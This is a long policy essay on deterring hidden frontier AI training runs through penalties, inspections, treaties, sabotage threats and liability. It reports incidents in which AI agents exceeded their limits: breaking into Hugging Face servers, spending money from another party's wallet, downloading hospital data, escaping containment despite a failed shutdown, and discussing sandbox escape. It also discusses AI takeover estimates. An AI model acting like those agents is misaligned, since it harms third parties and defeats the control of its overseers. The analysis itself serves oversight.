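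A later review by several of the same researchers, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), was more favourable to inspection. It combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect varied between types of study. Combining measures worked more consistently. The most promising policies involved regular inspections along with some cooperation or education.

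The two reviews give little reason to rely on fines alone, but they don't prove that fines fail. The studies behind the 2014 results compared different companies at a single point in time. If regulators punish the worst offenders most, this kind of comparison can make punishment look useless even when it works. The reviews also cover offences ranging from price-fixing to pollution, and a typical one has little in common with a secret training run.

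Large penalties might deter companies more than they deter burglars. Many crimes are impulsive, while a developer normally plans a large run for months and has lawyers who can work out the maximum fine. It also has a reputation to lose. Nagin notes that for individuals, the social and economic consequences of an arrest may be far worse than the formal punishment, and the same could be true for a developer that lost investors or customers after a scandal. But Volkswagen had the same reasons for caution and broke the rules anyway.

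A penalty's average effect is less reassuring for AI training than for street crime, because few developers train the largest models and one hidden run might be enough to do the damage. A city would be much safer if a penalty deterred 90 percent of burglars. But if a penalty gave each of ten developers an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be only 35 percent.

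The small number of leading developers also makes it easier to raise the chance of detection. Police in Minneapolis received half of their calls from 3 percent of the city's addresses, which is why concentrated patrols worked there. The largest training runs are even more concentrated, so a regulator could keep auditors at every leading developer all year instead of choosing a few to inspect. Five auditors at each of ten companies would total 50, less than a fifth of the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

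## Can penalties deter a developer backed by a state?

Volkswagen paid its $20 billion because American courts could reach the company's money and the American government wanted them to. Neither may be true when a state backs the developer. State backing can lower the penalty (F), raise the gain (G) and reduce the chance of detection (p), all of which make pF > G harder to satisfy.

Suppose a government promises to repay a share s of any fine. The company then loses only (1 − s)F, so the fine deters it only if

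p(1 − s)F > G

If a government repays half of a developer's fine, it weakens the penalty as much as a regulator would by settling for half. In the running example, where the company gains $400 million and faces a $1 billion fine, the fine cannot deter it if the government repays 60 percent or more. A promise to waive the fine has the same effect, and a government that also shields managers from prosecution removes the threat of prison.

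A state backer can raise the gain from an unreported run because it may want the model for its security as well as for profit. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that leading models are starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese army, which is buying both AI models and advanced American chips. The documents are evidence of demand, not of hidden training runs. If a state values a model at $10 billion, a $1 billion fine won't deter it, even if the fine is certain.

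A state also controls much of the evidence. It can refuse entry to inspectors, seal records and imprison witnesses. If fear cuts each insider's chance of exposing a run from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the run would have to involve 255 insiders, rather than 26, for the chance of exposure to reach 40 percent.

On the other hand, a state's project attracts foreign intelligence agencies, which can intercept messages, trace payments and recruit sources. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by such means and forbade interference. AI research is harder to spot than a missile programme because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

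### Foreign projects, secret projects at home and protected companies

A regulator has least power over a foreign state's own project. The European Commission can fine a Chinese company that sells models in Europe a percentage of its turnover, but a military laboratory sells nothing there and has no turnover. Many developers fall between these two cases. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China's release of models for anyone to download is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital. If the state wants what a company is hiding, it has little reason to help foreign investigators. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified Chinese universities and institutes as buyers of restricted chips, and most of them have ties to the government and the defence industry.

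A government that fined its own secret domestic project would only move money from one department to another. The law may not require the project to be reported. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Employees who report the project may be prosecuted for revealing secrets, and the civilian regulator may lack the clearance to hear what they know.

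The remaining options are mostly internal to the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led project be required to report upwards at regular intervals, when its compute passes set thresholds, and when a model shows worrying abilities. The paper also proposes formal ways for staff to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 directive from CIA director James Schlesinger telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. These measures could expose a project that officials were hiding from the president or parliament, but they would be much less effective if the president had ordered the secrecy.

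A private company with political protection is still subject to the law, but it may expect the government to treat it leniently. In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, ruled out his return, then reinstated him after 11 days. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the board cited input from senior levels of the US government, and President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Nothing in the episode shows that the government waived a legal penalty, but managers at other strategically important companies may have noticed its support for Huang.

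A company that hopes its government will rescue it has less reason to fear a fine, just as it would if it had been promised repayment. But one government's favour doesn't bind regulators elsewhere, and it may not outlast the next election. The European Commission ordinarily has at least five years to impose a fine, so the favour may end before that time runs out. Ordinary penalties therefore deter a protected company more than a state project, provided that at least one independent authority can collect money from the company.

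### How much computing power could a state hide?

The most detailed public estimate concerns China and comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each country would move nearly all its AI chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit, and auditors at the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

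In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it started a year before the agreement. The central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario has a smaller covert project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world total in the scenario is about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development.

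The table converts these figures into training time, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. The last column shows how long the hidden project would need to match a run that used 100 million chips for a month (about 10²⁹ FLOP).

| Share of the world's AI compute | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to match a month on 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 14 days | 42 years |
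| 0.25% (scenario branch) | 500,000 | 6 days | 17 years |
| 0.75% (central estimate) | 1.5 million | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1 day | 3 years |

Even the smallest of these hidden projects could exceed today's reporting thresholds many times a year, but none could keep up with the largest open projects through computing power alone. The group relies on this gap. It would let the open projects' compute grow but restrict new algorithms, because good algorithms would spread to a hidden project and chips would not.

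The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Both sides are competent:** the United States carries out the group's policies well, and China runs its diversion well. Worse American enforcement would leave more chips unaccounted for.
- **China starts one year ahead:** a state that had begun earlier could have hidden more.
- **Only unambiguous evidence counts:** the United States might have strong suspicions about a project that the estimate treats as hidden.
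- **The estimate stops when the deal begins:** it leaves out the chance of finding the project later, which the group thinks is high for a large one.

The range is also an 80 percent interval, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the result as America being confident about at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, which is a much stronger claim. Epoch AI's figures on smuggled chips imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share held, 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be roughly 15 percent of China's. That would leave about 85 percent, which an American president deciding whether to sign would probably find less reassuring than 98.5 percent.

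### Sanctions, chips and walking away

Other governments can't fine a foreign army, but they can impose losses on the country behind it. Let L be the size of the loss, c the chance that they act once they have the evidence, and V the model's security value. Hiding a run is then a bad bet for the state if

p × c × L > G + V

Suppose the model is worth $10.4 billion to the state and its developer together, and sanctions would cost the country $50 billion. To deter them, the chance of being both discovered and sanctioned has to exceed about 21 percent. A 40 percent chance of detection is enough if other governments are certain to respond, but not if they are only 50 percent likely to.

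The threat of sanctions deters a state only if they would impose a further loss. Iraq was already under sanctions when inspectors uncovered its nuclear programme, so threatening it with sanctions again would have done little to deter it. Restrictions on chip exports have the same limit, because a country can only threaten to withhold what it still sells. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, describe the chip supply chain as the most fragile and specialised industry in the world, and think that either the United States or China could slow the other severely by attacking it or restricting exports. But a hidden project that already has 500,000 chips could complete dozens of runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before it needed more.

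If a hidden run breaks an agreement, the other side can stop complying too. This threat is more credible than sanctions because the country that withdraws can train its own models again. It is weakest against a state that expects to be ahead by the time its run is discovered. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. So if the United States learned after a year that China had never stopped, it would already have lost its lead.

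*AI 2040* includes a far harsher penalty, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own as a result. A blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan gives governments almost no options between arguing and carrying out that destruction. When the two governments in the scenario disagree over a new training method, their leaders call each other, bargain and threaten. The post also points out that a government might start the destruction for reasons unrelated to a dispute. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from destroying both countries' chips. One of the scenario's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that the group would gladly adopt a better one.

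A government is unlikely to wreck its own AI industry over one doubtful discrepancy, and its rival knows that. Small violations would therefore still need the milder responses that Baker and colleagues suggest.

### The threat of sabotage

Sabotage can take away the gain itself, much as a court might confiscate a company's profits. Suppose an attack would destroy $10 billion worth of equipment and work. That loss could never deter the state if it kept its $10.4 billion model, but a 51 percent chance of detection and attack would be enough if the attack also destroyed the model. The saboteur has to act before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere, so sabotage, unlike sanctions, depends on timely detection.

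In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy based on this threat. They expect any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI to face preventive sabotage by its rivals, ranging from covert corruption of training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Supporters add that governments should make the threat explicit and prepare for it. No country could then race ahead alone, so development would have to proceed on terms the others could accept.

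Some evidence suggests that the attacks would work. Relatively cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months, according to a study covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

But those buildings were known, and a state that fears sabotage has a stronger reason to build secret ones. The threat works better against a large open project than a hidden one.

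The evidence for a hidden project will also usually be ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect it. The equivalent for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a rival is doing something dangerous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a hidden project. It then sees a pattern of electricity use that would appear 60 percent of the time if there were such a project, and 10 percent of the time if there weren't. The chance that the project exists rises only to 40 percent, so a government that attacked on that evidence would more often than not be attacking a rival that had no hidden project.

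Covert sabotage is also hard to attribute. If a training run fails because someone has corrupted its data, the developer may blame a software fault and start again, without realising it has been punished for cheating. If it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. An open attack is easier to recognise as punishment, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. Choussat and Khoja, who regard sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail, warn that retaliation could escalate into a wider conflict.

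### Inspectors now, or new instruments first?

Sceptics of an agreement with China argue that neither country will accept monitoring that exposes its trade secrets, and that the tools for monitoring without exposing them aren't ready. A determined government might fake the record of what its chips were doing, extract secret keys from the hardware, or use lasers to flip bits in memory. Choussat and Khoja answer that the two countries could do without these monitoring tools by letting each other's inspectors into their leading AI companies. They prefer this approach, which they call whole-lab inspection.

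The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. AI agents would search the material for possible violations, while inspectors questioned staff and examined machines. To find projects outside the declared companies, the two governments would obtain production and sales records from the chip makers, compare them with the declared chips, and check satellite images and electricity use.

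The proposal has precedents. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Nobody has tried placing inspectors from a rival country at an AI company, and counting warheads is much simpler than deciding whether a piece of code belongs to a forbidden project.

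Choussat and Khoja argue that losing secrets to inspectors would matter little, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards, and spies can steal most of the rest. This is probably too optimistic. Lohn pointed out in April 2026 that China couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos model and would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. If some secrets are still safe, the country with more of them gives up more by letting inspectors in.

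Those who want new instruments first have in mind an agreement under which data centres can keep running. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres turn back on. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology is one to two years away.

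Inspectors can easily tell that a data centre is switched off. An agreement that allowed ordinary business would require them to establish that a busy one spent every hour serving customers, which is much harder. Choussat and Khoja think that people with full access could do it. They may be right about a company whose management cooperates, but a government could order the company to prepare false logs before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then need independent measurements, and therefore the instruments.

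Regulators could start with people because the two approaches don't compete. Inspectors could begin with a shutdown or a narrow ban while engineers test the instruments in real data centres. Inspectors inside the companies might also notice leading researchers leaving for unexplained jobs. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier research number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Such departures will become a less useful clue as AI systems take over more of the research.

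### A draft treaty and its witnesses

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European reporting threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

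The low limit on chips means a hidden site would be illegal whatever it was doing, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove a training run had taken place. But the limit wouldn't stop all useful work. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which no known method could reliably detect. Many ideas that succeed at that scale fail in larger models, so the researchers would still need a bigger cluster eventually.

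Unlike an ordinary regulator, the draft agreement relies on sanctions and visa bans against members and outsiders, and on disrupting a project if those fail. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it, and that it could expose sensitive information.

Intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers would all help find hidden chips. Exposing a state's secret project is riskier than exposing a company, because the whistleblower may go to prison rather than just lose a job, and the state may also punish relatives. Using the draft treaty as a framework, Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If that raised each insider's chance of exposing a project from 0.2 to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 50 insiders did so would rise from about 10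 to 39 percent.

Asylum helps only people who can leave, and a government can take away its researchers' passports or let them travel only while their families stay at home. The offer of asylum could also attract people with invented stories, which a rival government might want to believe. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews held inside the country to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of one of that state's officials.

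A witness who does get out can supply the address of a particular building, which satellites may not reveal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty with the same rule could make refusal itself a violation. Governments could then sanction a state for keeping inspectors out, without having to prove what was in the building.

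## Can penalties deter a run that could cause irreversible catastrophe?

Most AI developers have no state to shield them, and courts can collect fines from them. Some people still doubt that penalties are enough to deter the most dangerous training runs, because a model might do irreversible damage. They argue that the harm might cost more than any developer can pay, that it might happen before anyone discovers the run, and that the developer might expect success to put it beyond punishment.

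### Harm too large to pay for

A large enough disaster would make every AI developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full cost. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which would cover about one eight-hundredth of that cost.

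Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates from developers' finances in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion bill. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic might survive only if investors gave them more money. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

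This argument depends on the penalty having to match the harm. That is true when victims sue for damages, but a fine for failing to report a run only has to outweigh what the developer gains by hiding it. The regulator can also impose the fine before the model has harmed anyone. The argument about the size of the penalty therefore mostly fails for companies with enough assets to pay the fine.

A few developers will hide a run despite the penalties. A factory that breaks pollution rules can usually pay for at least some of the damage. No developer could do that after a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so even one hidden run might be too many.

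### Harm before discovery

A late penalty can still deter, because the developer decides before the run starts whether to hide it. The argument that penalties come too late therefore applies to developers that the penalty failed to deter, perhaps because they misjudged their chance of being caught. Preventing harm in those cases depends on someone discovering the run in time.

Incidents that OpenAI reported in 2026 provide some evidence about how soon harm can occur. In these incidents, models that OpenAI was still training or testing got into other organisations' systems. These were not unreported runs, and OpenAI disclosed most of the incidents itself. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face, which mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs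 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the first known sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent gets unauthorised access to the internet | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 9 July | An agent breaks into an application that another company's customer is running | 58 |
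| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement | 70 |

An internal team had noticed the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand their significance. So OpenAI needed more than two months to connect the signs, even though it had all the logs. A regulator that didn't know about the run would have had none of this information. If the chance of discovering a hidden run is 15 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the chance in the 58 days before the first break-in is about 2.5 percent. For an even chance of discovery in that time, the yearly chance would have to be about 99 percent.

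A full training run usually takes two to six months, so a model could do comparable harm before a typical run finishes.

Other incidents took longer to come to light. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June. OpenAI didn't discover the spending until September. Another model bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website. Of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page at the time, most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

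Even quick detection doesn't always stop a model. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

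The public record probably leaves out some incidents. Outside researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) criticises the company for not disclosing this sooner. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that its list relies mostly on public reporting, and that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe cases.

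These incidents show that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, but not that the harm can be catastrophic. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, which is serious but mostly repairable. The argument from timing holds only if a model can also do something irreversible in the same few weeks, and no model is known to have done that.

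The incidents also show that a report is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI knew about its own training runs, and its models still got out. But a regulator can require safeguards during training and testing only if it knows about a run. OpenAI says one such safeguard, its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses for public ChatGPT models made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems.

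### Developers that expect to escape

A developer might hope that a model will make it so rich or powerful that nobody can punish it. Let w be the developer's own estimate of the chance that this happens, and V the value it places on that outcome. If the run doesn't succeed in this way, the developer faces the usual gain G, penalty F and detection probability p. The penalty then deters only if

(1 − w)(pF − G) > wV

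With a $400 million gain, a $1 billion fine and a 50 percent chance of detection, hiding the run would normally lose the developer $100 million on average. But a 1 percent chance of a prize worth more than $9.9 billion would make it worthwhile. Doubling the fine would raise the prize needed to about $59 billion. Heavier penalties therefore help, but they would not deter a developer that thinks it could win trillions.

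The prize gives a developer a reason to hide a run only if reporting it would reduce the chance of winning. If the regulator would have allowed the run, the developer could have reported it and had the same chance at the prize. This argument is therefore strongest when the regulator would stop or delay a reported run, which is also when the public most needs the report.

There is little direct evidence that developers think this way. The AI Futures Project worries that governments could lose the power to shut down AI companies before people agree that anything irreversible has happened. Governments clearly have that power for now. The United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and California is suing OpenAI. But deterrence depends on what the developer believes, and Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry full of start-ups. There may also be a "winner's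 curse", in which the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

One reply is that developers don't want a catastrophe. Their managers have careers, families and shares, and most would rather report a run than risk everything on escaping the law. This is a good answer to the argument about escaping punishment. It is weaker against the other two because accidents can happen without bad intentions, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to.

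A company that wants to survive can still be less careful than the public would like. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a project with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $200,000. For everyone else, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion at about $10 million per life, the figure the interviewer gives for American regulators. The company therefore has reason to go ahead, even though the expected loss to everyone else exceeds the expected profit without counting future generations.

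### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophes that almost happened. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he proposes three changes to American law:

- **Strict liability:** victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless.
- **Punitive damages:** when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would also charge the developer for the larger risk it took.
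- **Compulsory insurance:** a developer would need liability insurance before training or releasing a potentially dangerous model, with more cover for more dangerous ones.

Weil's example of a smaller harm is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The harm is limited and the victims can sue, but the system's behaviour suggests that its developer couldn't have been sure it wouldn't do something worse.

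The punitive damages could be enormous. Suppose, using Weil's figures, that releasing a model carries a 0.01 percent risk of a disaster with a million deaths and a 0.0001 percent risk of human extinction. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the model was certain to cause one smaller harm that led to a lawsuit, the court would add $81 billion to the damages. If only one such model in ten led to a lawsuit, the court would have to add $810 billion to create the same incentive. Punitive damages are meant to address harms too large for companies to pay for, but few companies could pay that much either. They work better for less extreme risks. With one lawsuit for every ten models, the first risk alone would require $10 billion, roughly the most that Weil says insurance policies now cover.

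Punitive damages also depend on warning shots, smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. Such incidents do occur, and OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages won't work for dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots, and that they are weak against governments and foreign companies with few local assets. A company might also eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the large risk. A developer that kept its run secret would have an extra reason to hide incidents, because a lawsuit could expose the run.

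In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds legal and practical objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and the American Constitution may not allow it. Estimates of the larger risk would vary widely between courts, and companies might decide that money is better spent on lawyers than on safety. Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts about the risks. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people had predicted, a method that rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest. Developers would take part, but the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

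Insurance and fees come before training, so they handle the timing problem better than lawsuits do. Insurance also helps if a developer's managers dismiss the danger, because they have to convince an insurer. Insurers would be putting their own capital behind their assessments, as Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. But an insurer that has promised to pay up to $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $16 trillion one, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between them.

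Neither insurance nor a fee works on a run that regulators don't know about, and both could encourage developers to hide runs. If either costs $200 million, the gain from hiding the run in the example rises from $400 million to $600 million. A $1 billion fine then deters hiding only if the probability of detection exceeds 60 percent, up from 40 percent. A developer that expects to escape punishment would have even less reason to buy the insurance. Regulators therefore need a reliable way to find large runs if they want to price the risk.

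Joint liability might make unreported runs more likely to be discovered. Oxford Law Blogs describes a plan to make all the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Each company would then have a reason to watch its rivals, and might notice one buying chips or hiring staff for an unexplained project. The companies' combined assets would still fall far short of the cost of the worst disasters.

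Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of some scholars that lawsuits are a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He argues that governments don't yet know which precautions would make AI safe, and that liability makes companies work it out. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insurance by more than the extra safety is worth.

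### AI systems and people who don't fear punishment

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, has no money to lose and may not be deterred by the prospect of being caught. Weil suggests that it might already have achieved its goals by the time it is caught. In the cryptocurrency incident, the model questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, reasoned that the money was effectively abandoned, and spent it. But some agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part, apparently because they judged the attack wrong.

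An AI system might even start a training run of its own. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used it to train anything. A company couldn't report a run it didn't know about, so a fine for failing to report it wouldn't affect the decision to start it. The fine would still give the company a reason to track what its chips were doing.

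A fanatical group that wants to cause a disaster is harder to influence. It might be able to afford a run, since one at the European threshold costs perhaps $7 million to $25 million. But the group would need thousands of chips, and the people who sell or rent chips usually fear punishment. A cloud provider that risks a large fine for failing to check its customers might turn the group away or report it. This wouldn't help if the group already owned the chips or had stolen a finished model.

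Inspections designed mainly to deter also work less well against such people. The 100 random checks a year in the earlier example would deter many companies, but a group that doesn't care about being caught would still have a 45 percent chance of avoiding detection. To stop such a group, inspectors have to find the run while it is happening and be able to shut it down.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

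The case for expensive prevention depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates differ enormously. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research at full speed and have a 75 percent chance of permanently seizing control from people. Strict safety rules reduce that chance to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies. The group says it is highly uncertain about these numbers. It contrasts them with the American safety limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

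Many people think such figures are far too high. Weil mentions Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, as someone who doesn't really believe AI threatens human survival. Trout notes that many experts expect AI to soon be capable of causing major catastrophes, but that there is little consensus.

People also disagree about what OpenAI's incidents mean. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test with weaker safeguards than public models have, so one could see their behaviour as an overzealous attempt to pass. Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, thinks the debate about whether AI can be trusted risks missing the main lesson. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* uses an old thought experiment to answer the defence that the agents were only doing what they were told. In it, an AI told to make as many paperclips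 as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only following instructions.

The incidents make it harder to claim that AI systems will stay within their limits by default. They are much weaker evidence about whether a future system could do irreversible damage, because breaking into servers falls far short of disabling a country or starting a pandemic.

The expected loss depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose penalties work so well that only one dangerous run a century stays hidden. If each such run has a 1 percent chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1.6 billion a year, and it would be far larger if the disaster could end in human extinction. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $160,000 a year, which might be less than the cost of one inspector.

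## How much assurance does each level of risk justify?

A regulator can use the same kind of multiplication to decide how much checking to pay for. Let a be the chance that some developer tries to hide a dangerous run in a given year, m the chance that nobody finds and stops the run in time, and H the average harm it would then do. The rule is

expected loss per year = a × m × H

Penalties lower a, because fewer developers try. Technical assurance lowers m, because inspectors miss fewer runs, and it also lowers a if developers fear discovery. Once a government has decided how large an expected loss it will tolerate, the largest acceptable value of m is

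m = tolerated loss / (a × H)

Suppose the chance of an attempt, a, is 5 percent and the regulator tolerates a loss of €50 million a year. If the run would do €10 billion of harm, m can be at most 10 percent, so inspectors have to stop at least nine attempts in ten. If it would do €10 trillion of harm, m can be at most 0.01 percent, or one miss in 10,000 attempts. If the harm would be below €1 billion, the regulator doesn't need timely detection at all, though there must still be some chance of discovering the run later for penalties to keep a at 5 percent.

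Checks could greatly reduce the chance that a developer tries to cheat, but this effect is hard to measure. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its safeguards glossary (2022) and expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect cheating. In the €10 billion case, raising the chance of timely detection from 10 to 90 percent cuts the expected loss from €450 million to €50 million a year. If fear of the checks also cut the yearly chance of an attempt from 5 to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to €10 million. The real figure would probably be higher, because the developers who still tried would tend to be those who had found a gap in the checks.

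### How much the guesses matter

The table shows the largest acceptable value of m for a tolerated loss of €50 million a year.

| Harm from a run that nobody stops | 0.5% chance of an attempt | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 100% | 10% | 2.5% |
| €100 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.25% |
| €1 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| €10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0025% |

Nobody knows which column or row is right, because there is no public case of a hidden run on which to base a, and experts disagree enormously about H. If a regulator's best guess leads to 1 percent, but its estimates of a and H could be wrong by factors of three and ten in either direction, the right answer could be anywhere from 0.03 to 30 percent. A few random inspections might achieve 30 percent, but no known system is likely to achieve 0.03 percent.

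Uncertainty about the harm usually justifies more checking, because the rule uses the average harm. If a regulator is 99 percent sure that the harm would be €10 billion but sees a 1 percent chance of €10 trillion, the average is about €110 billion, and m has to fall from 10 percent to 0.9 percent. A critic could fairly object that most of the budget then depends on a 1 percent guess with little evidence behind it.

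The rule is more useful for comparing two options than for setting an exact target. An extra check is worthwhile if it costs less than a × H times the reduction in m. Applying this test still requires guesses about the inputs, but it can rule out checks that would cost more than they save even on pessimistic assumptions.

### When detection isn't enough

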